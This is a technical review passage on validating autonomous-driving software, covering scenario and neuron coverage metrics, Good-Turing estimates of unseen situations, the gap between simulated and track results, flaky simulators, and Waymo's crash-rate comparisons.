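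Requirements coverage is only as reliable as the rule that scores each test. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The simulator's built-in score counted any turning after the controller had handed back control. It ranked one pair of controller settings best, with 54.2% success, although the controller never completed the turn with those settings. The car had typically turned only 158 degrees when the controller handed back control, and it coasted through the rest.

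ODD coverage depends on how finely the domain is divided. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, are enough for a perfect score. It also distinguishes coverage of the ODD from coverage of the recorded data. A catalogue could describe every event in a year of recordings and still contain no snow. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures coverage as the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number its classifier can distinguish. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 classes, and the rare combinations take far more driving to observe. A list of the unobserved classes is probably more useful to a tester than the percentage.

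A situation in the test plan may never occur in the run, for example because a cut-in fails to trigger. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for simulators built on a learned model of the world, therefore compares the conditions a tester requested with those that occurred. It reports coverage alongside the number of valid failures, distinct kinds of failure, and runs spoiled by simulator errors. If coverage is low, many failures may all be of one kind, and if many runs are invalid, a high coverage score may include credit for implausible events. Some researchers also use "situation" for the arrangement of objects before the simulation starts, according to *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). Coverage in that sense does not measure anything that happens afterwards.

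### Combinations of parameters

Suppose a scenario has 20 parameters and the tester picks 5 values for each. There are

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

combinations. At 47 seconds per run, the speed of the trucking simulations described earlier, one machine would need about 140 million years to run them all.

Testers can settle for pairwise coverage, a criterion that also appears in European aviation guidance. It requires every pair of values from two different parameters to occur together in at least one test. With three parameters of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

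| Test | Weather | Light | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Absent |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Present |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Present |
| 4 | Rain | Dusk | Absent |

A car that overlooks cyclists only in rain at dusk passes all four tests.

Covering pairs of values instead of every full combination reduces the number of tests more as parameters are added. Twenty parameters with 5 values each have 4,750 pairs of values, and each test contains 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But there are 142,500 combinations of three values, and 50 tests contain at most 57,000 of them. At least 60% of these combinations would go untested, and any failures that need them would be missed. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and in practice probably a few hundred. That is feasible, but it can still miss failures that need four conditions.

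Pairwise testing works well if most failures need only one or two conditions, but many driving failures need more. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are common in training data. If the pole is fixed and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

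Pairwise tests also use only the values that the tester chose. A failure region that spans 1% of the range of each of three continuous parameters fills $0.01^3$, or one millionth, of the space. A grid with five evenly spaced values per parameter has 125 points and would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of hitting such a region if it were randomly placed. Random sampling would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. The region could still matter on the road, because real traffic doesn't spread evenly over the parameter space. If the dangerous values are ten times as common as average for each parameter, and the parameters are independent, the region accounts for one encounter in 1,000.

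A search can have complete coverage by one measure and still miss some outcomes. In the J-turn study, Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran all 1,152 combinations of six parameters, then checked how many of the successful runs a smaller search would have found. That search tried every value of every parameter in 631 runs, so its coverage of values was 100%. It found 181 of the 195 successful runs but missed two small pockets of success after all 68 of its runs in and around them failed. This omission is harmless, but the same search could miss a pocket of failures when testing a better controller.

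The parameters also interacted. Ending the spin later helped when the car was reversing at 10 metres per second but prevented it from completing the turn at 6, so varying one parameter at a time would have been misleading. Across the grid, 16.9% of the runs passed, compared with a reported 90.11% under the conditions in which the controller was developed. This comparison exaggerates the controller's weakness because the grid also changed the controller's learned switching points, and six of the twelve combinations of these points never succeeded.

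### Code and neurons

Testers of conventional software often measure which lines of code their tests have run. Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, so the measure at least distinguished between networks and test sets.

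Later experiments examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images for six combinations of network and data. It grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. It then compared the number of faults with seven coverage measures, based on neuron activity or on how surprising an image was given the training data. Only 18 of the 210 comparisons showed a statistically significant positive correlation.

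In all 30 of its comparisons, a measure of how much the images differed from one another correlated with the number of faults found. The correlations were modest, at 0.28 to 0.39 for one of the networks, so even the variety of a test set only weakly predicts how many faults it will find. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion about robustness.

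Coverage-guided tests may still find faults that other methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared them with gradient-based tests, which apply the small input changes calculated to be most likely to cause an error. The coverage-guided tests were less effective overall, but the defects they found were not repaired by retraining on the gradient-based failures. All of this evidence comes from networks much simpler than a driving system, and it gives a developer little reason to cite neuron coverage as evidence of safety.

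### Good-Turing estimates of unseen types

Measuring coverage of probability mass requires an estimate of how much future traffic belongs to types that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to make one at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. If $N_1$ types have appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimated chance that the next observation is of a new type is

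$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 traffic events and 40 scenario types have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event is of a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because 40 of the recorded events are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, and the next event is in almost the same position relative to the existing records. The recorded types therefore cover about 99.6% of the probability mass, but a fleet that meets 1,000 events a day would at first still meet about four a day of a type it had never seen.

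The method assumes that the events are independent and that future traffic follows the same distribution. Opening a service in a new city breaks the second assumption. The sampling error can also be large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution. For 10,000 observations, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the unseen share is at most 1.7 percentage points above its average value. That margin is four times the estimate in the example.

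The estimate also depends on the definition of a type. If the only types were "motorway" and "not motorway", neither would appear exactly once, so the estimated unseen share would be zero. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that predefined tags can't reveal a scenario that no tag describes. The lorry carrying traffic lights would be recorded as an ordinary lorry and counted as a type already seen.

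The same paper also describes the reverse method, which assumes a probability for an unseen type and calculates how many events a developer needs to see it. If the type makes up one event in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 events for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If there are 100 such types, a 95% chance of seeing all of them requires about 76,000 events.

A learned controller usually needs many examples of a type of condition, so seeing it once may not be enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good-Turing to estimate the total probability of conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Neither version estimates how dangerous the missing conditions are.

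### The heavy-tail argument

Even a small share of unseen situations could make safety very hard to achieve through testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
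|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly always once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No more surprises, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second scenario, the tail of rare events is so heavy that a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 fixes have almost no benefit. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never achieve acceptable safety.

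One reply is that nobody has shown that the real world resembles the second case, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Developers could check this by counting repeats in their own records. Both cases produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but almost all are repeats of a known kind in the first case and almost none are in the second. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 99% of the next surprises in the second case would be of a new kind.

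*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general reason to expect many kinds of unusual situation. It argues that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and that fixing one doesn't fix the others. A response to the post uses the example of an insurance company to object that real losses have an upper limit. This is true of the damage from one event, but it doesn't limit the number of different events.

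A stronger objection is that one repair can prevent many kinds of surprise. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate training for sofas and ladders. If each of the roughly 1,000 repairs in the second world also removed 50 kinds of surprise that nobody had seen, the rate of surprises would fall by about half instead of 1%. Whether learned controllers generalize this well has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between hazards.

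In a more recent essay, Koopman accepts that developers don't need to catch every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, but expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Until then, robotaxis depend on remote human assistants for unfamiliar situations. But the car must first detect that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

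### From full coverage to a safety claim

A developer might argue: "We covered the domain and saw no failure, so the system is safe." The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The defined set contains every condition that matters in the domain.
2. The tests exercised every part of that set.
3. If the vehicle would fail in reality, the simulated run fails too, and the failure rule detects it.
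4. Within each part of the set, a pass in the tested case implies a pass in all the others.
5. The system on the road is the system that the developer tested.

A coverage figure supports only the second premise. The fourth is a regularity assumption, which engineers routinely rely on. For example, if a bridge carries 40 tonnes, they don't test it again with 30. The Deep-PrAE method needs a similar assumption to rule out failures between its tested points.

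Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether driving software deserves this trust. They tested eight open-source systems, four of them conventional and four end-to-end networks, on merging, changing lane and crossing junctions. They looked for two properties:

- **Rationality:** a system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. If it can safely pull out in front of a vehicle 30 metres away, it should manage at 40 metres.
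- **Determinacy:** a system that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it when it starts from any point along the way.

Five of the eight systems were not rational, because they had safety failures in tests that were easier than ones they had passed. All four networks failed this way, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests for the affected manoeuvres. Apollo was the only conventional system that did, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. Such failures are hard to find because testers have no reason to look for them in easier tests.

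None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. In one test, the CARLA simulator's autopilot crossed a junction safely in front of another vehicle. When Li and colleagues restarted it from a position and speed it had passed through during that run, it accelerated more gently and crashed. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from the point where it reached that speed while braking from 30.

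Learning can't be the only cause, since the conventional systems also failed the determinacy tests. One possible explanation is that some controllers keep a memory of recent steps, which a restart erases. Commercial systems may also behave more consistently than these open ones. But without evidence of regularity, a pass applies only to the case the developer ran. Li and colleagues recommend designing driving software to have both properties, though they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end network.

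A developer who can't assume regularity can sample at random within each part of the set and use the $3/n$ rule to bound the failure rate there.

### Reused tests and retrained models

Failures found in testing are useful training data, but a scenario becomes much less useful as a test once developers have trained on it. A pass may then mean only that the controller has learned that scenario. Guo and colleagues used generated crashes to improve a lane-following planner. On the scenes used for tuning, the planner's failure rate fell by 100% under mild attacks by other vehicles and by 43% under stronger ones. On scenes kept out of the tuning, it fell by only 30–37.5%. Even those reductions may be too high an estimate, since both groups of scenes came from the same data set and the same attack method.

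Held-out tests also become weaker evidence if developers consult them repeatedly. If developers retrain a controller until it passes the same 300 scenarios, a clean record is the condition for stopping, so the $3/n$ rule no longer gives a valid 1% bound on the failure rate.

Reporting only the best result from several versions of a controller makes the bound invalid, even if each version is tested on fresh scenarios. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure probability of 1% per run, and each is tested on 300 new random runs. Any one version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 64%. To keep the bound valid, the developer has to choose the final version first and then test it on new scenarios.

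Retraining also violates the fifth premise of the coverage argument, since the network may then fail in different situations, as TaxiNet did. Retraining may not fix the original fault either. Koopman cites a 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

After a controller is retrained, the scenario catalogue and a Good-Turing estimate based on recorded traffic remain usable, because neither depends on the controller. Pass results, like miles driven by an older version, don't carry over automatically. Coverage of the situations met during runs also needs measuring again, since a car that drives differently gets into different situations.

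The same caution applies to statistical models built around one system's behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that test distributions found for one system may not transfer to another implementation. It makes an exception for conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive, which testers can safely leave out.

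## Whether simulated results hold on the track

Evidence from simulation counts only if a real car would behave much like the simulated one. A simulator can produce a failure that would not happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. It can also miss a real failure, which is worse because the fault may reach the road.

### Physics, sensors and software faults

Errors in a simulator's vehicle physics change how the simulated car responds to a command. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², but the real brakes slow it at only 5 m/s² on a wet road. From 20 m/s, the simulated car stops in 25 metres and the real one in 40. If a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead, the simulation misses a crash. If the two braking figures were swapped, the simulation would show a crash that would not happen on the road.

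Errors in sensor data change what the car detects. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the tests in a simulated copy. They used two driving systems: an end-to-end network that steers from camera images, and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also ran two hybrid setups, in which the real car received either fully simulated sensor data or its own sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

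| Test | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows false failures. Using real images removed them but using the real car's physics did not, so the simulated images caused them. In the other two rows, the simulation missed real failures. When the testers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so the failures came from errors in detecting the obstacles.

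The simulated physics was wrong too. Left turns had a radius 45% too small, possibly because the simulator's makers had calibrated it on right turns. The physics errors mattered less than the sensor errors, but this result came from a small car at indoor speeds, so it is weak evidence about how much physics errors would matter when a car skids on a motorway.

The third source of error is the simulator's own software. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports a bug in CARLA that let a car drive through a street barrier. The car did so in all ten repeats of the test, but the simulator reported anything from zero to five collisions, and a report of zero hides a failure. A simulator that schedules tasks by the real clock can also introduce timing errors, because a slow computer may deliver a braking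 command late. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

### The track experiment

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln car running the Apollo driving software at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned the site to build a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on.

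A Scenic program randomly chose three values: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, and it failed to do so in about 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases.

The testers plotted the results and picked seven cases to run on the track. Two had failed (F), three had passed but lay close to failing cases (M), and two had passed with only safe cases around them (S). They left out one group of failures that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set this up, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the testers completed only 23 runs.

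| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance on the track (m) | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

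Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of cases that had failed in simulation were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Only 2% of the simulated cases had failed, so finding five unsafe runs in eight shows that simulation was useful for choosing track tests.

The 93.3% is weaker support for trusting a simulated pass. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. Simulated passes are also so common that even a low failure rate would mean many failures on the track. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes failed there, that would be about 85 failures, compared with about 16 from the cases that failed in simulation. The true number is probably lower, since two-thirds of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for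 being close to failures.

M3's unsafe run on the track was a near miss, although the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away, further than in S1. A tester who looked only at the robustness value would have judged M3 safer than S1. The failures in neighbouring test cases were a better warning of the danger in M3.

To find out how much of the difference came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took measurements from four track runs and simulated each run five times with the measured values. At the worst moment, the real and simulated paths still differed by roughly 5 to 11 on a measure that combines position error in metres and timing error in seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not capture a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

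### Tests that change their verdict

The five simulations of each track run also differed from one another. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Testers call a test flaky if it can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five set-ups using the CARLA and BeamNG simulators. Between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the set-up and the requirement. In one CARLA test, the car drove normally the first time, but on a later run it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building.

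Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 40 of them (31%) the number of violations varied between repeats. This is a looser criterion than a change between pass and fail, because a car that runs one red light in one repeat and two in the next has failed both times. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, each of the 200 scenarios gave the same result on every repeat, though the driving network was also different. Drone test results also vary between repeats, according to *SensoDat* (2024).

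A flaky test can hide a failure. If a test fails in 20% of repeats, a search that runs it once has an 80% chance of recording a pass. With ten repeats, the chance that every run passes falls to 11%. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they repeated each test and kept the worst result, but such a total can include artefacts like the crash into the building. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) instead discarded its flaky tests, 1% to 5% of the total. This makes the data cleaner but probably also removes cases near the boundary between passing and failing, which are often the most informative.

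Fixing the simulator may not make test results repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a robot controlled by a generative model that can choose different actions from the same starting point and instruction. Learned driving software that samples its actions could do the same, and testers would then need to report a failure rate for each scenario instead of a single pass or fail result.

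### Disagreement between simulators

Test results can also depend on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), searches in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, each produced 400 pedestrian scenarios, of which 57% were unsafe in PreScan and 59% in Pro-SiVIC. Although these rates are similar, a scenario that fails in one simulator may not fail in the other.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested whether failures of three lane-keeping systems found in one simulator also occurred in others. When a search used one simulator, on average only 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. Their tool MultiSim runs every scenario in several simulators during the search, which raised the share to 70%.

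They treat a failure that occurs in every simulator as a genuine defect. But simulators can share an error, such as camera images that are too clean. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn that simulators can agree with each other without agreeing with physical tests. A tester who keeps only the shared failures may also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce.

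### Combining cheap and detailed simulators

Detailed simulators are slow, so some methods do part of the work in a cheap one. The adaptive stress testing method described earlier finds a crash in a simple simulator and then adapts it to a detailed one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, choose the simulator separately for each scenario:

1. They run a sample of scenarios in both simulators. The cheap one gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles and uses a simple model of the car's motion.
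2. They train a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two verdicts will agree.
3. During the search, the program uses the cheap simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise.

In the same search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and it ran that simulator 31% fewer times. The counts include only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, but nobody reproduced those failures with a real car.

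The two simulators gave the same result in 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the driving software. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, which is less than a tenth of those that failed in at least one. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. In two of the three test problems, 16% and 20% of these failed. SimFusion therefore provides much better evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none.

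### Learned simulators

In a conventional simulator, engineers model the scene and the sensors by hand. A learned simulator uses a neural network, trained on recorded drives, to generate the camera images or the lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Some reconstruct a recorded street and show it from new positions, while others use a diffusion model to generate new scenes. Waymo has announced a world model that can generate data for several sensors and lets testers control what it generates.

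Realistic images are only part of what a test needs. A neural network can respond differently to a simulated image and a real one even when the two look alike. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which covers all kinds of simulator, 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor data or object detection. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight of those reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

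Learned simulators also have difficulty when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the recording car stayed in the middle of its lane as it passed a parked van, and the controller under test swerves 2 metres to the left. The simulator has to invent what the cameras would see from there, including a child behind the van who does not appear in the recording, and no real image exists to compare with the invented one. Dangerous runs are especially likely to leave the recorded path, so a simulator can match its recordings closely and still be unreliable in the tests that matter most. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that the Waymo announcement makes it important to evaluate new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

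A learned simulator can also fail on the same objects as the controller it tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller mishandles 5% of unusual objects and the simulator misrepresents 5%. If these errors are unrelated, the simulator misrepresents only 5% of the objects that the controller mishandles. But if both learned from the same recordings and fail on objects missing from them, the simulator could misrepresent nearly all of the objects that the controller mishandles. For example, it might draw the lorry carrying traffic lights as an ordinary lorry, and the controller would pass the test.

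The small-car tests showed a similar effect with a hand-built simulator. The end-to-end network, trained in one room, failed every real run in a second room. It passed every simulated run of the second room, probably because the simulator left out the background changes that made the network fail.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend evaluating a learned simulator on data that was not used to train either the simulator or the controller. That may not be enough if the new data comes from the same fleet in the same cities, because the same objects may be missing from it. A tester who suspects a problem with a particular object can film a real one and compare the controller's response to the footage with its response to the generated version. Neither check would reveal an object that is missing from all the recordings and nobody has thought of.

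### The content of a credibility argument

Simulator credibility means the documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for a stated use. UN guidelines on automated driving recommend comparing simulated results with physical tests and justifying the use of simulated results for conditions those tests didn't cover. The track experiment has enough data to show what an argument for a simulator's credibility would need.

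How much simulator error is acceptable depends on the intended use. The simulator did well at finding cases worth repeating on the track, where a false alarm wastes about 15 minutes. If the car were to be approved for this junction on simulated passes alone, failures that the simulator missed would matter most.

The validation data should pair simulated and track runs of the same software in the same situation, and none of the pairs should have been used to tune the simulator. A developer should report false and hidden failures separately, because a single agreement rate can be high just because most runs pass.

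An error bound then turns simulated results into claims about the real car. If the simulator overstates the smallest distance by at most $\varepsilon$ metres, the real car meets the requirement whenever

$$d_{\text{sim}} > 2.5 + \varepsilon.$$

The largest overstatement in the track experiment was 3.91 metres, in M3 (5.85 − 1.94). With that value of $\varepsilon$, the simulated car would have to stay more than 6.4 metres away. None of the seven cases reached 6 metres, so none could be approved from simulation, including the four that were safe in every track run. Part of the error came from starting the dummy by hand, and better equipment would give a tighter bound.

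A later run could also exceed the largest error seen so far. If the next run were interchangeable with the 23 earlier ones, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 24. But the 23 runs were repeats of seven chosen cases, so this figure doesn't apply to a new case, let alone a new junction.

Finally, the developer has to state how far beyond the validation data the argument's conclusions apply. The experiment covered one right turn, one dummy and one version of Apollo. Retraining the controller or updating the simulator can change which errors matter, so after either change the developer has to repeat the old comparisons or show that they still apply.

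### Crashes without validation data

Many of the crashes that developers most want to simulate are too dangerous to stage. A developer might, for example, have validated a simulator at up to 50 km/h on a dry track and want to use it for a cut-in at 130 km/h in heavy rain.

The developer can start by validating the parts separately. Braking can be tested at 130 km/h on an empty wet track, and its physics is well understood. But an error bound in metres established at low speed doesn't hold at higher speeds. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 109 metres from 130 km/h. If the simulator's stopping distances are 5% too short, the error is 0.8 metres at 50 km/h and more than 5 metres at 130 km/h.

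For a learned perception system, no comparable formula predicts how errors grow with speed or spray. Li and colleagues found that end-to-end networks could fail tests that were easier than ones they had passed, so good detection at 50 km/h on a dry road is weak evidence about detection in heavy rain. Validated parts can also fail when combined. In the small-car tests, the modular system passed every real and simulated run when it was given the true obstacle positions. When it used its own detection, it failed half the real runs and none of the simulated ones.

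Statistical corrections don't solve this problem either. Sim2Val, one of the methods in the survey, uses paired real and simulated runs to improve estimates of real performance. The simplest correction of this kind adds the average difference between the real and simulated results to the simulated estimate. If neither the real nor the simulated car crashes in any pair, the correction to the crash rate is zero, no matter how inaccurate the simulated crash rate is.

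The developer can still defend a narrower claim. Whether the car avoids a collision depends on what happens before contact, so near misses with soft targets can test much of the sequence without a crash. The simulation might then support the claim that the car stops in time if it detects the other vehicle within half a second. The developer would need separate evidence from real sensors to show that the car detects the vehicle that quickly in heavy rain. Until that evidence exists, the verdict on the whole scenario should stay open. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using unresolved cases like this to decide which physical tests to run next.

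## Simulation evidence compared with the record on public roads

Track tests compare a simulator with reality in a few chosen cases. Driving on public roads is a broader check because it shows how a system performs after passing its simulated tests. Waymo is the best company to examine, since it has published both simulation studies and crash data for its robotaxis.

### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

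Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, simulated past crashes with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. They started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. By the time the study was published, Waymo was running a driverless taxi service in part of the city.

1. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use its work.
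2. The researchers identified the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, and the responder, who had to react to it.
3. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed its approach so that the two road users would collide if neither reacted, and the other one never took evasive action.
4. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

The study excluded crashes that had no usable records, happened on faster roads than Waymo then served, or involved no car the software could drive. In the remaining 72 crashes, the software replaced 91 drivers in simulation. When it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%) and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit its car from behind, as in the original crash.

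The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence. Most of the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap, and software written to obey traffic law rarely does these things. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, replaying human crashes can't reveal every way an automated car might cause a crash. The responder results are more informative, but with only 39 cases the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 92%. The simulation also held the sensors at their average performance, and it left out most of the surrounding traffic, so other vehicles rarely blocked the car's view.

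In 16 of the responder cases, Waymo's software had to brake or swerve urgently. A follow-up study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software in these cases with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and the model driver avoided 10. The model driver approached each conflict at the speed the software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the emergency response.

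### Collision tests against the attentive driver

Waymo uses the same model driver as a pass mark before it starts driverless service in a new area. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each of more than 13,000 scenarios, another road user does something surprising, and 48% of the scenarios include a pedestrian or cyclist. Most scenarios used sensor data recorded on a test track, sometimes with the other road users' speeds or positions changed to make the conflict more urgent.

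Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. In each group, its software had to cause no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver. The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions.

The tests themselves were checked in two ways. The first check repeated about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies and the same software. One condition was that the simulator produce at least as many collisions as the track did. This guards against a simulator that is too lenient overall, but it compares only totals, so a crash that happens only in simulation can offset a crash that the simulator missed in another scenario.

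The second check was for missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have crashed. The catalogue didn't cover 106 of them, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Missing 25% of the events is a high share for a catalogue that drew on years of driving, although predicted crashes are probably unusual more often than ordinary conflicts are. Waymo added the missing scenarios.

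The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the tests don't predict a crash rate. Their result amounts to a claim that Waymo's software responds to other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive human would. Road data can't test that claim directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

### Crash rates through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where it drives most. Some of those human drivers are drunk or distracted, so the comparison sets an easier standard than the model driver does.

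The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, treating the human rate as exactly known.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

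The intervals account only for chance variation. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also can't confirm a serious injury until it has the police report, so the count of three could rise. Newer cars are unlikely to explain much of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for people driving recent models.

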